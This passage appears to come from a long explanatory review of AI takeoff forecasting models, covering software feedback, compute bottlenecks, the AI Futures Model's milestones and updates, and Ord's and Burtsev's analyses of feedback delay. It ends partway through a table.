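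The first result is the same in both columns, presumably because the simulations that accelerate offset those that slow down. So the chance of making three years of progress in one year depends mainly on the assumed initial speed-up, which comes largely from the same kind of evidence as AI 2027's multipliers. Feedback matters much more for the two four-month results, because few or no simulations start at the speeds they require.

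Even when r starts above 1, acceleration ends before software reaches its ceiling. Davidson and Houlden reduce r by a fixed amount with each doubling of software, so that it reaches zero at the ceiling. If r starts at r₀, it falls to 1 after a fraction 1 − 1/r₀ of the doublings, and progress then starts to slow. With a starting value of 1.2, this happens a sixth of the way to the ceiling. If the ceiling is ten orders of magnitude away, that is after fewer than two orders of magnitude. With a starting value of 3.6, acceleration continues for 72% of the way.

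The ceiling is the weakest input. Davidson and Houlden estimate that AI would need about four orders of magnitude of improvement to learn as efficiently as people do. They list possible sources of improvement beyond that, such as better data and learning algorithms, but say their estimates for these involve "a fair amount of guesswork". The estimates matter most for the ten-year results. At recent rates, ten years of progress takes ten orders of magnitude, and roughly half of the simulations have a ceiling below that, so they could not produce ten years of progress at any speed.

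Three years of progress is roughly the difference between GPT-2 and the first version of ChatGPT, but here the progress would start from AI that could already do all the research at an AI company. Davidson and Houlden also convert the AI 2027 takeoff forecast into years of progress. They calculate, very roughly, that its median case has six years of progress in the first eight months and ten years in the first thirteen months. They put the probability of a faster takeoff than that at about 20%.

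### Gradual automation in the Full Takeoff Model

Davidson and Houlden's main simulation starts when AI can do all of the research. Davidson had modelled the years before that point in his Full Takeoff Model, published in 2023 by the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. In that model, takeoff begins when AI could readily automate 20% of the world's cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and ends when AI could automate all of them. This end point is therefore close to the point where AI 2027 starts measuring takeoff. Davidson treated the step from full automation to superintelligence separately and guessed that it would take less than a year.

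The model first measures how much harder the second milestone is than the first. Davidson's best guess was that it requires 10,000 times as much effective compute, or four orders of magnitude more, although anything from one to eight seemed plausible. He then estimated how quickly the effective compute in the largest training run would grow. It is the product of three quantities:

effective compute = software efficiency × computing power per dollar × dollars spent.

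Their growth rates add up. Software and hardware improve through research, following equations like Jones's, and spending rises as AI becomes more valuable.

In Davidson's model, as effective compute grows, AI automates software research, hardware research and the wider economy task by task. All three gradually speed up, though the tasks AI can't yet do still limit the pace. The rate doesn't jump at 20% or 100% automation, because Davidson uses those points only to mark the start and end of the period he measures.

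Davidson's estimates changed considerably as he added detail:

| Version of the model | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|
| Human investment only, simple calculation | 8 years |
| Human investment only, with more bottlenecks | 12 years |
| AI automation added | 5 years |
| Smaller gaps when human-level AI is easy to build | 4 years |
| AI research possibly easier to automate than other work | 3 years |

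Automation shortens the takeoff from 12 years to 5, so progress is about 2.4 times as fast on average. The last two rows are medians from simulations that draw the inputs from ranges. In the final version, 80% of the simulated takeoffs last between 0.8 and 12.5 years. Davidson widened this range to between 0.3 and 20 years in his own forecast, because the model leaves out some kinds of sudden progress and most delays in training and using AI.

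Takeoffs shorter than a year mostly happen when the gap is small and companies have plenty of room to increase spending. If human-level AI is easy to build, companies will reach the 20% milestone while the largest training run still uses a small share of the world's chips. They can then cross much of the gap by using more of those chips for a single run. Takeoff therefore tends to be faster when human-level AI arrives earlier.

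These results are now mainly of historical interest. The model's median date for human-level AI was 2043. It assumed that software efficiency doubled about once a year and that effective compute grew by about half an order of magnitude a year without help from AI. Davidson and Houlden put the recent growth in effective compute at a full order of magnitude a year. At that rate, Davidson's four orders of magnitude would take 4 years instead of 8, even without any acceleration from AI. This changes only one number in the simple calculation, and companies may not be able to increase their spending fast enough to sustain that rate.

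### Bottlenecks in labour and compute

The usual argument against fast takeoff relies on Amdahl's law, the rule from computer engineering behind the earlier table of human bottlenecks. If a fraction f of a process becomes s times as fast, the whole process becomes

1/((1 − f) + f/s)

times as fast. In AI research, the part that doesn't speed up could be running the experiments.

But Amdahl's law assumes that the experiments stay the same. Kokotajlo and Lifland's list of gains from near-instant coding includes smaller and better-designed experiments, which need less compute. How much this helps depends on how far labour can replace compute, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. The table shows how much research effort increases at three values of σ, if experiment compute is fixed and labour and compute start out equally important.

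| Labour multiplied by | σ = 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | σ = 0.9 | σ = 0.5 (Amdahl's law) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 17 | 2.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 88 | 2.0 |
| Infinity | No limit | 512 | 2 |

With ten times as much labour, the first two columns differ by less than 10%, so it would be hard to distinguish them using historical data. With a million times as much, they differ by a factor of 11. Davidson and Houlden assume that σ is 1, and they start their simulation with 900 times as much labour. Any value below 1 would put a limit on research effort at fixed compute, so progress would eventually slow down, though if σ is 0.9, the slowdown could still come after a very large advance.

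Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure σ in 2025 from how AI companies' use of labour and compute changed with their relative prices. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. One difficulty is that nobody knows whether experiments have to become larger as the models do. If they don't, better software lets a fixed stock of chips run more experiments. Forethought relies on this possibility as one way around the compute bottleneck. If experiments have to keep pace with the largest models, software gains ease the bottleneck much less. Experiments already use most of the computing power, including 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, by one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

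A company could measure σ by randomly assigning different amounts of labour and compute to research teams. Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI labour to reduce the cost. An even cheaper method would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

Better algorithms may also need more compute before they are of any use. Cunningham and colleagues cite research by Hans Gundlach and others showing that recent algorithms have brought larger gains to large models than to small ones. They illustrate an extreme version of this with the equation

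capability = min(A, T) × T,

where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. Once A exceeds T, improving the algorithms further has no effect until compute grows. A software intelligence explosion would then stall regardless of r. But companies may have concentrated on algorithms that suit large models because they expected compute to keep growing. If compute stopped growing, researchers would have more reason to look for algorithms that work well without it.

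AI might also improve only some parts of the software. Suppose the software needs two processes, and its total compute is the sum of what each uses. If AI cuts the compute for one to almost nothing, the other still needs as much as before, and total efficiency stops rising. Some parts also have little room for improvement. A program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can at most double its efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts, which end when the part that AI can't improve uses most of the compute.

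Training time is a separate obstacle, since a new model can take months to train however quickly researchers design it. Forethought argues that companies could use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training runs. Davidson and Houlden included this in a variant of their model, and their broad conclusions stayed the same.

### Feedback through hardware and the economy

Models that hold compute fixed leave out some bottlenecks but also some sources of growth, because better AI could help design chips and earn the money to buy them. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model research as a network in which progress in one field raises productivity in others. Growth can then accelerate even if no field could accelerate by itself.

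Suppose that making software 1% better raises the rate of software improvement by 0.9% and the rate of chip improvement by 0.2%. Making chips 1% better raises the same two rates by 0.3% and 0.8%. If only software improves, its rate of improvement rises by a smaller percentage than its level, so its percentage growth slows down. The same is true of chips. But if software improves by 3% and chips by 2%, the rate of software improvement rises by

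3 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.3 = 3.3%,

and the rate of chip improvement by

3 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.8 = 2.2%.

Both rates rise by a larger percentage than the levels, so growth accelerates. This happens whenever the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of these four effects is above 1, and here it is 1.1.

The same condition can include an economic loop, in which AI increases output and some of the extra output pays for more research. In a simple simulation based on recent trends, Davidson and colleagues find that automating all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors produces a singularity within six years. So an r below 1 would rule out self-sustaining acceleration from software alone, but not from software, hardware and investment together.

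These wider loops are probably slower than the software loop, but their effect on growth is better established. In a review of the economics of advanced AI, Trammell and Korinek find that automating production, so that machines can build more machines, would dramatically raise economic growth under a wide range of assumptions. Automating research would speed up that change but might not cause it alone.

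Bottlenecks don't overturn the result of Davidson and colleagues if AI takes over the remaining tasks quickly enough. Under Amdahl's law, for example, halving the share of work that AI can't speed up doubles the maximum speed. If that share halves every year, the maximum speed doubles every year until the remaining tasks prove too hard to automate.

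## The AI Futures Model: simulating the path between milestones

The AI Futures Model, which replaced the AI 2027 takeoff forecast in December 2025, calculates the progress multiplier instead of setting it at each milestone. It runs one set of equations from the past to superintelligence, and the milestones only mark where a different part of the feedback becomes important. Lifland, Kokotajlo and their colleagues at the AI Futures Project built it to forecast when takeoff begins and how long it lasts.

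### One loop, three stages

The model repeats the same calculation throughout:

1. The effective compute behind the best AI determines what share of coding tasks AI can do and how good its research taste is.
2. The coding done by people and AI, combined with experiment compute, determines how many experiments the company gets through.
3. Multiplying that by research taste gives research effort.
4. Research effort makes software more efficient, with diminishing returns, as in Jones's equation.
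5. Better software and additional training compute raise effective compute, and the loop starts again.

The first stage ends with the automated coder (AC). A company with an AC could remove all its human coders and still progress as fast as it would with human coders and no AI. The AC is a weaker milestone than the superhuman coder (SC), which also had to be 30 times as fast and 30 times as numerous as the human staff. The December version estimates the effective compute an AC would need by extrapolating METR's time horizon to the length the forecaster thinks an AC requires. It allows for slower growth in compute and staff, for AI's own help with research, and for successive doublings of the time horizon becoming easier.

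The share of coding tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve. By default the curve levels off at 105%, so it crosses 100% at a specific level of effective compute. If it levelled off at exactly 100%, people would always have some coding left to do. The threshold therefore results from the modellers' choice of curve.

During the second stage, AI's research taste improves until it matches that of the company's best researcher, which makes the AI a superhuman AI researcher (SAR). The definition no longer requires 30 times the speed and numbers. Faster coding helps less and less during this stage because the company runs short of compute for experiments. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland recalled that even unlimited coding labour would speed up research only about 15 times in the model if taste and compute stayed the same. Better taste gets more out of each experiment, so its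 benefits aren't limited as early. The length of this stage depends on how much automated coding speeds up research, how much taste the AC already has and how quickly its taste improves.

In the third stage, AI does all the research. The model tracks the superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) and artificial superintelligence (ASI), and adds a milestone called top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It infers these general abilities from research ability, a translation the AI Futures Project describes as very rough. Progress eventually levels off as AI approaches the limits of intelligence, so no run reaches infinity.

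Like the old forecast, the new model assumes that gains from better taste continue at the same rate far above the human range. In December, Lifland estimated that the best researcher's taste is worth 3.7 times the median researcher's. An SIAR's taste would then be worth 51 times the median researcher's (3.7³) and 14 times the best researcher's, before any allowance for limits.

### Which inputs rest on data

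The AI Futures Project acknowledges that only some of the parameters have an empirical basis and that the rest are intuitive guesses.

| Input | Main basis |
|---|---|
| Current growth of the time horizon | METR's measurements, plus judgement about how much weight to give recent ones |
| Horizon an AC needs | Judgement: in December, 3 years of work for Kokotajlo and over a century for Lifland |
| Whether horizon doublings get easier | Judgement, with some weight on fitting the past |
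| Future compute and staff | Projections |
| How quickly ideas get harder to find | A fit to the history of AI progress since the 2010s |
| Gap in taste between the best and median researchers | Mostly surveys |
| How quickly AI's taste improves | The speed at which AI passed through the human range at other skills |

The first four inputs mostly affect when the AC arrives, and the last three matter more for the takeoff after it. The estimate in the final row is better than a guess, but it assumes that research taste will develop like skills that are easier to measure.

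### The taste-only singularity

The fastest takeoffs in the model usually involve what the AI Futures Project calls a taste-only singularity. The condition for one is that, after AI has taken over all the research, progress would still speed up from better taste alone if coding and compute stopped improving.

Whether progress accelerates depends on two quantities. The first, m, is the number of doublings in research taste that come with each doubling of software efficiency. The second, β, is the number of doublings in accumulated research effort needed to double software efficiency, as in Jones's equation. Better software raises research taste, which raises research effort. Progress accelerates if m is greater than β, because effort then grows faster than the difficulty of the remaining problems.

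The doubling ratio is

b = 2^(β/m − 1),

which is the simplest formula from the previous section with r equal to m/β. It compares successive doublings of the progress multiplier. Lifland's median values appear to be 0.248 for m and 0.315 for β, so b is about 1.2 and each doubling takes 20% longer than the last. In the AI 2027 forecast, b was about 0.7, according to the AI Futures Project.

The table shows how long the multiplier would take to double six times, for instance from 25 to 1,600, if the first doubling took three months.

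| Doubling ratio | Time for six doublings |
|---|---|
| 0.7 (AI 2027) | 9 months |
| 1.0 | 18 months |
| 1.2 (Lifland's median case) | 30 months |

These times leave out growth in compute, which the full model includes. They also leave out the limits of intelligence, which the AI Futures Project says usually have little effect before ASI.

With m at 0.248, software efficiency has to double about four times for the progress multiplier to double once. The 20% slowdown therefore means that each doubling of software efficiency takes only about 5% longer than the one before, so the median case is fairly close to the boundary between slowing down and speeding up.

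### How fast takeoff is with Lifland's parameters

The median case slows down, but the results vary widely. In 38% of the simulations, successive doublings get shorter, and 17% are at least as aggressive as AI 2027, with b below 0.7. The AI Futures Project attributes most of the change from the old forecast to a lower estimate of how quickly AI's taste improves.

More runs match AI 2027's takeoff speed than match its feedback. The 38% chance mentioned earlier, of a takeoff as fast as the old median, is separate from the 38% of runs with a taste-only singularity. Growing compute and some further help from automated coding can make takeoff fast even when taste alone would not.

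Lifland also adjusted the results for things that the model leaves out:

| Time from AC to ASI | Model | Lifland's adjusted view |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 year | 26% | 30% |
| Less than 3 years | 43% | 60% |

Lifland raised the chances mainly because AI could also automate chip design, chip production and the wider economy. These would take longer to have an effect than better software, so he raised the three-year figure more. A company with an enormous supply of AI labour could also switch to research that needs less compute. He thought correcting unknown mistakes in the model would, on average, make its takeoff slower, but gave this less weight. He told AXRP that his median time from AC to superintelligence was two years, with about a one in five chance of ten years or more.

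In the simulations, runs that reach an SC early tend to have a fast takeoff. Among the runs that reach an SC in 2027, 35% have a lower b than AI 2027's median parameters, compared with 17% of all runs. This pattern comes partly from the modellers' assumption that AI which improves quickly at coding also tends to improve quickly at taste. Kokotajlo was unsure that the pattern is right, because a late takeoff could be extremely fast. If AI takes longer to automate research, companies will have far more compute by then, and the first methods that work may use it wastefully, which would leave a great deal for AI to improve at once.

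### Why the superhuman coder moved by five years

The new model can also forecast the older SC milestone, so we can compare it directly with AI 2027's simpler timelines model. With Lifland's median parameters, the old model reached an SC in January 2027 and the new one reaches it in December 2031. The AI Futures Project breaks down the difference roughly as follows:

| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| Less help from AI before the SC arrives | 2 years |
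| New parameter estimates | 1 year |
| Slower growth in compute and staff | 1 year |
| Including experiment compute as an input | 1 year |

The first change corrected a mistake about diminishing returns. Faster research uses up the easier ideas sooner, but the old model assumed that if AI doubled the speed of software research, software would keep improving twice as fast for as long as the help lasted. Suppose research effort triples every year and software has been growing at the steady rate that this supports. If AI then makes effort permanently twice what it would have been, software stays ahead of where it would have been without AI. But under Jones's equation it improves twice as fast only at first, 1.2 times as fast after a year and 1.06 times as fast after two.

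Lifland explained to AXRP that the AI 2027 takeoff forecast avoided this error because its human-only times already included the difficulty of the remaining work.

The rest of the two-year delay came from the interpolation rule. In the old timelines model, an AI halfway to an SC, measured in orders of magnitude of effective compute, gave half the SC's speed-up on a logarithmic scale. For example, if an SC makes research 5 times as fast and present AI gives no help, the halfway system makes it 2.2 times as fast. In the new model, AIs at intermediate levels help much less. About half of the difference in early help came from the interpolation bug described earlier, and the rest came from the old model's more optimistic rule.

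Only about 0.6 years of the five-year shift came from time horizons growing more slowly than the old parameters predicted. The AI Futures Project says improvements to the model changed its views more than new evidence did. The size of the shift also depends on which version of the old model is used for comparison. The exponential version gave September 2028, three and a quarter years before the new date.

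### Forecasts of the first threshold in 2026

New evidence mattered more in the next few months. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, moved Kokotajlo's median for the AC from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Time horizons had kept growing quickly, and Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, while Lifland shortened his from 5.5 to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an AC needs from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

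Their medians for TED-AI moved about a year and a half earlier, much the same as for the AC. The update made only minor changes to Kokotajlo's takeoff parameters, so his forecasts for the later milestones moved earlier mainly because takeoff was forecast to begin sooner.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added two other ways of estimating when the AC will arrive. One extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers, and the other uses the leading AI company's revenue. The project now gives coding uplift the most weight, partly because its researchers disagree less about how much uplift an AC would provide than about what time horizon it would need.

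A simplified version of the uplift method assumes that u − 1, where u is the uplift, doubles at regular intervals. It needs only three inputs, which Kokotajlo set at 2 for current uplift, 5 months for the doubling time and 20 for the uplift of an AC. With these values, u − 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the AC arrives in about May 2028. If current uplift is only 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound, the AC arrives almost two years later.

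The three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as some reason for more confidence. The agreement is encouraging, but it is limited evidence because the same forecasters, who already had dates in mind, chose the parameters for all three. They said they had tried not to look at the results first but could have been subconsciously biased. Lifland had looked at the simplified uplift model's results before setting his uplift parameters. The overall forecast moved only slightly earlier.

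The August update also clarified that the dates assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdowns by governments or anyone else. Some authors had already assumed this, although the project's documentation implied the opposite, so comparisons with earlier forecasts are less exact.

### Changes to takeoff itself

The August version began to simulate the training of the leading model, because a company usually has to train a model before it can benefit from a better algorithm. This made takeoff somewhat slower and reduced the chance of a very fast one. Lifland also raised his estimates of research taste after seeing early results from an evaluation by P-Zero Research, and that change made takeoff faster.

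The AI Futures Project gives each author's new taste estimates but not the resulting values of b. We can approximate those values by starting from Lifland's December case and changing only the two taste parameters: how quickly AI's taste climbs through the human range, and how many times more valuable the best researcher's taste is than the median researcher's. In the model, m is proportional to the first parameter and to the logarithm of the second.

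| Taste estimates | Speed of improvement | Best-to-median ratio | Recalculated b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, December 2025 | 2.1 | 3.7 | 1.21 |
| Lifland, August 2026 | 2.3 | 4.0 | 1.07 |
| Brendan Halstead, August 2026 | 2.69 | 4.35 | 0.92 |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 0.89 |

This recalculation uses Lifland's December β for everyone, so it doesn't reproduce any author's full forecast. But it shows that a small change is enough to cross the boundary. Lifland's revision removes about two thirds of the 20% slowdown, and Halstead's and Kokotajlo's estimates turn the slowdown into acceleration. Better measurements of research taste could therefore determine whether the model's median case contains a taste-only singularity.

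Halstead, who joined the forecast in August, also changed the simulated takeoffs directly. He capped the time from AC to TED-AI in each run at two, five or ten years, or left it uncapped, with equal probability, to allow for automated chip development. He gave each run a 25% chance of a six-month minimum for the same period, to allow for unknown delays. These limits are reasonable ways to express doubt about the model, but they are judgements about how long takeoff will last, not results of the feedback equations.

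### What the grading of AI 2027 can test

The AI Futures Project also compares real events with the AI 2027 scenario. In April it estimated that events were moving at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. In August it estimated about 70% to 90%, depending on which measures it included and how it combined them. If progress continued at 75% of the scenario's pace, the AC would arrive in mid-2027.

The predictions varied widely in accuracy, which a single percentage doesn't show. The project thought the scenario had described coding automation in early 2026 very accurately, but its account of mid-2026 was less accurate. China does not appear to have consolidated its AI companies as the scenario described. Progress in AI's effect on software research was also slower than progress on other measures, partly because the project now thinks the effect started smaller than it had assumed.

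The grading supports the scenario's general account of progress toward the first threshold. It can't test the later phases, because every graded prediction concerns the period before AI automates coding. Two models could agree about progress up to the AC and then predict takeoffs of one year and ten years. Rescaling the whole scenario by the same percentage assumes that its predictions will be off by the same proportion after the threshold as before it. The speed-up from AI so far is slightly relevant to takeoff, but it mostly reflects help with coding, whereas the later phases depend on research taste far above the human level.

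### Criticism of the model

Thomas Kwa of METR, who built the simpler timelines model mentioned earlier, argues that the AI Futures Model is too sensitive to the time horizon. He says that changing one parameter, which sets how much easier or harder each successive doubling of the horizon is, can move the AC's forecast arrival from 2028 to 2049. He doubts that anyone can define the horizon of very long tasks well enough to estimate this parameter. The August version partly addresses this criticism by giving more weight to coding uplift.

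Kwa also objects to the model's complexity. Its 33 parameters, compared with 8 in his own model, make it harder to understand and easier to overfit. Still, he finds its conclusions about timelines fairly robust to simplification. His own forecast of 2032 assumes that AI never automates all of AI research and that horizons don't grow superexponentially. But his model leaves out superhuman research taste, so its results give little support to the part of the AI Futures Model that determines takeoff.

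Testing either model against the past is difficult. Kwa thinks a useful backtest of his model is probably not feasible, because AI did very little AI research before 2025. The AI Futures Model fits β to earlier progress, but people did almost all the research during that period, so a good fit can show how quickly ideas became harder for people to find, but not how quickly AI's research taste would improve.

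The model may also understate how much taste depends on experiments. Researchers learn which ideas are promising by trying them, and that experience loses value when the field moves on to new methods or much larger models. If AI has to keep relearning taste this way, a shortage of compute for experiments would slow the growth of taste as well as the testing of ideas. The parameter m could then fall during takeoff, even if AI had passed through the human range quickly.

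Kokotajlo trusts the model less for takeoff than for timelines, because few people have studied takeoff and nobody understands it well. In December he wrote that disputes about how to model takeoff mattered more at that stage than evidence about parameter values. The taste estimates show that parameters can also matter a lot, but the retraining change supports his point. Until August, the model let better algorithms improve AI during takeoff without accounting for the time needed to train a new model, and adjusting m or β would not have revealed that omission.

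## Feedback delay and whether a capability threshold is the right trigger

An AI company that finds a better training algorithm has to train a model with it before that model can do better research. Most of the equations so far leave out this delay, so in them research speeds up as soon as software improves. Two papers from August and September 2026 include it. In the first, Toby Ord works out when self-improvement can reach a singularity. In the second, Mikhail Burtsev argues that a property of the whole research system triggers self-amplifying progress, and that this property need not change at any particular level of AI capability. If Burtsev is right, a threshold model may change its growth rate at the wrong point.

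### Solomonoff's shrinking doublings

Ord's argument is easiest to see in a toy model that Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. Solomonoff supposed that AI had taken over the work of making computers faster. The first doubling of computer speed takes two years. The AI researchers then run twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third takes half a year, and so on:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4.

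Infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Yudkowsky's example of the chip engineers uses the same arithmetic, but Ord emphasizes that progress happens in steps. The researchers speed up only when they have new machines to run on, and each new machine is only twice as fast as the last, so the singularity comes entirely from the steps getting shorter.

Suppose no doubling can take less than three months. The first four doublings go as before, and every later one takes three months. After four years, Solomonoff's computers would be infinitely fast, but with this limit they are 32 times as fast as at the start. Their speed then grows sixteenfold a year, which is extremely fast but only exponential.

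The roboticist Hans Moravec later asked how much faster each generation of machines has to be to produce a singularity. There is a singularity if the nth generation is n² times as fast as the first, but not if it is only n times as fast.

### Ord's condition for a singularity

Ord calls the time for one trip round the feedback loop the generation time. Let Tₙ be the length of the nth generation and ΔAₙ the capability it adds. Ord proves that capability reaches infinity at a definite date exactly when two conditions hold:

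- T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite, so that infinitely many generations fit into a finite time.
- ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … is infinite, so that capability passes every level.

The proof has two cases. If only finitely many generations occur before a given date, and each adds a finite amount, capability on that date is finite. If infinitely many occur but their gains add up to a finite total, capability rises by at most that total.

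A singularity requires both conditions. If the generation times shrink as 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, their sum is infinite, and no rate of improvement per generation can produce a singularity. If they shrink slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01, the gains per generation can shrink as 1/n and capability still reaches infinity in finite time.

That example also shows that the theorem is of little use to an observer. Suppose the first generation takes six months. The millionth generation then arrives after about 86 months in the 1/n case, which never reaches a singularity, and after about 81 months in the 1/n^1.01 case, which reaches one after roughly 50 years. Someone who measured either process for seven years would see about a million generations and still have great difficulty telling which process it was.

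Ord accepts that no measurement over a limited period can confirm or rule out a singularity without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve, because a singularity depends on the whole future of the process. He counts a period of accelerating returns as limited evidence for one, and suggests that governments require AI companies to report their generation times. Cunningham and colleagues also point out that acceleration at one time need not last, but add that even a temporary self-sustaining acceleration would be notable. Temporary acceleration matters more than a singularity for forecasting how long takeoff lasts.

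### Fast growth with a fixed generation time

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can shrink towards zero. Some improvement loops take decades, such as developing a successor to the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. Designing a better pretraining run takes months. An AI can redesign its scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions) in seconds, but that loop improves only a small part of the system and probably soon stops producing gains unless the model itself gets better.

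A floor on the generation time rules out a singularity but still allows growth faster than any exponential, because each generation can add a larger percentage than the one before. The table uses the hyperbolic law dA/dt = A², starting at A = 1, to compare continuous feedback with feedback that arrives only at the end of each generation.

| Time | Continuous feedback | Generations of a tenth of a year | Generations of one year |
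|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2 | 1.8 | 1 |
| 1 year | Infinite | 6.1 | 2 |
| 18 months | | 16,000 | 2 |
| 2 years | | More than 10¹⁰⁰ | 6 |
| 4 years | | | 1,806 |

If each generation takes about five weeks, capability stays finite at every date, but the explosion comes only a few months later than on the continuous curve. If each generation takes a year, the first two years look unremarkable. Ord's theorem is therefore a strong objection to infinite capability but a weak one to a fast takeoff, unless the generation time is long compared with the time the continuous curve would take to reach infinity.

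In both of the right-hand columns, the doubling time shrinks towards zero while the generation time stays fixed. So a forecast in which each doubling is shorter than the last doesn't imply that the generation time is shrinking, and Ord warns against substituting one for the other.

If each generation instead adds a fixed percentage, a floor on generation time leads to exponential growth. Ord finds this quite plausible. In Ord's sketch, growth starts as an exponential at human speed, speeds up as AI shortens the generation time, settles into a much faster exponential once the generation time can fall no further, and then levels off. These phases resemble those of a threshold model, but the changes happen where the generation time reaches its floor and where the room for improvement runs out, so nobody has to pick a level of ability in advance.

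Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, reach a similar result in a model based on Jones's research equation. With any fixed delay, capability never becomes infinite. If the returns parameter r is above 1, the logarithm of capability eventually grows by a factor of r during each delay. They take an illustrative r of about 1.39 from Chan and colleagues. With a six-month delay, the logarithm would double about every 13 months, so capability would go from 10 to 100 to 10,000 in a little over two years. Li and colleagues stress that their numbers are not forecasts.

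Overlapping training runs don't remove this delay. A company could start a new run every week and so get improved models weekly, but an idea found today still wouldn't speed up research until a full run using it had finished.

Ord told Rob Wiblin in July 2026 that recursive self-improvement probably won't ignite an intelligence explosion, stressing the "probably". In his paper, he doesn't treat the lack of a singularity as reassuring, because even if AI only made research ten times faster and never sped it up further, each year would bring as much progress as humans alone would make in a decade.

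### Two generations in AI 2027's last phase

The last phase of the AI 2027 takeoff forecast, from superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) to artificial superintelligence (ASI), lasts 0.16 years, or about 58 days. If a generation takes a month, just under two generations fit in that phase. Yet the forecast's progress multiplier rises smoothly from 250 to 2,000 during it, as if every advance sped up research the same day.

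We can recalculate the forecast from its published medians and let the multiplier rise only when the company finishes a new model. Each new model includes everything learned up to that point.

| Generation time | SIAR to ASI | Whole takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| None (smooth rise) | 1.9 months | 10.3 months |
| 1 month | 2.7 months | 12.7 months |
| 3 months | 4.2 months | 16.6 months |
| 6 months | 5.8 months | 21.3 months |

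These figures cover the time until the research for ASI is complete. Training a model that uses that research could take up to one more generation. If each generation lasts six months, the takeoff takes roughly twice as long.

However, the table favors the forecast because it puts no limit on how much work researchers can fit into one generation. In the row for three-month generations, if the last generation ran its full length, its model would draw on more than a century's worth of human-only research that no earlier model had used. The part needed to reach ASI is still 64 human-only years of research.

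Suppose researchers without AI help would train a new generation every six months. The 95 human-only years of the last phase would then contain 190 generations, and fitting them into 58 days would mean finishing one about every seven hours. Faster researchers may be able to skip many of those generations. But if a tenth of them had to be trained one after another, and each took a month, the last phase would take 19 months.

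So the assumed multiplier can take effect in 58 days only if most of the research doesn't depend on the results of full training runs. Small experiments are one way to achieve that. Another is to make gains through the tools, proofs and notes that AI systems produce, which *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes from improvements to an AI's design. Other systems can use a new tool immediately, without retraining. It is unknown how far such gains could go before they require a better underlying model, and Ord's doubts about scaffolds apply to them too.

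### Burtsev's reproduction number

In epidemiology, a reproduction number above 1 means that each case causes more than one further case, so an outbreak grows. Mikhail Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, defines a similar number for AI research. His model has four main ingredients:

- The recursive gain, a, is how much a small rise in AI's research capability would raise the productivity of later research if nothing got in the way.
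- The surviving share, χ, is the fraction of that gain that gets through evaluation, integration and training into the next system.
- The hardening rate, σ, is how much the same rise in capability lowers productivity because the remaining problems are harder.
- The delay, τ, is the time before an improvement comes back as faster research.

The reproduction number is

R = χa/σ.

Burtsev measures capability by the fall in the cost of a fixed set of tasks, on a logarithmic scale. Suppose a 1% fall in cost could make later research 4% more productive. If half of that gain remains after the pipeline, and the remaining problems become 1% harder, R is 0.5 × 4/1 = 2.

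To see what R does, imagine that a lucky discovery puts a company slightly ahead of where it would have been. Call the lead ξ, and let v be the speed at which capability is growing. Then

dξ/dt = −vσξ(t) + vχaξ(t − τ).

The first term shrinks the lead, because the company faces harder problems. The second enlarges it, because the lead the company had a time τ ago now speeds up its research. The two terms balance when χa = σ, which means R = 1. Small leads grow if R is above 1 and die away if it is below 1.

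If AI does all the research and Jones's equation holds, R is the returns parameter r. Burtsev extends this by separating out the surviving share and the delay, and by letting every part change over time. He notes that Cunningham and colleagues independently derived a closely related condition.

### Why fast progress does not show that R is above 1

The speed v multiplies both terms in the equation, so it cancels out when the terms balance. Doubling the money, people and compute can double the speed of progress without changing R. In Burtsev's baseline without feedback, for example, AI takes 24 years to reach the AGI level and 96 to reach the ASI level. Ten times as much baseline research would cut those times to 2.4 and 9.6 years, but R would still be zero.

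People could also make the opposite mistake and miss self-amplification that has already begun. Suppose vσ, the rate at which harder problems wear away a lead, is 1 per year, and the delay is six months. If R is 1.05, the system is self-amplifying, but a small lead takes about 21 years to double, so nobody would notice.

Acceleration takes a while to detect, even under ideal conditions. Li and colleagues calculate how many improvements an observer must see to tell a steady stream from one that speeds up. They assume the observer knows the starting rate and how quickly the rate would rise, which is far more than real observers know. With their illustrative settings of 10% per improvement and a 5% chance of error, the observer must see about 29 improvements, by which time capability has risen almost sixteenfold.

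### How the delay limits amplification

A lead grows as e^(λt), where the amplification rate λ satisfies

λ + vσ = vσR × e^(−λτ).

When research is fast or the delay is long, λ becomes small compared with vσ. We can drop it from the left side, which leaves e^(λτ) = R, so

λ ≈ ln(R)/τ.

A lead grows by a factor of R once per feedback delay. With R = 2 and a six-month delay, it doubles every six months, and extra research effort hardly changes that rate.

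| vσ per year | Doubling time of a lead, no delay | Doubling time, six-month delay |
|---|---|---|
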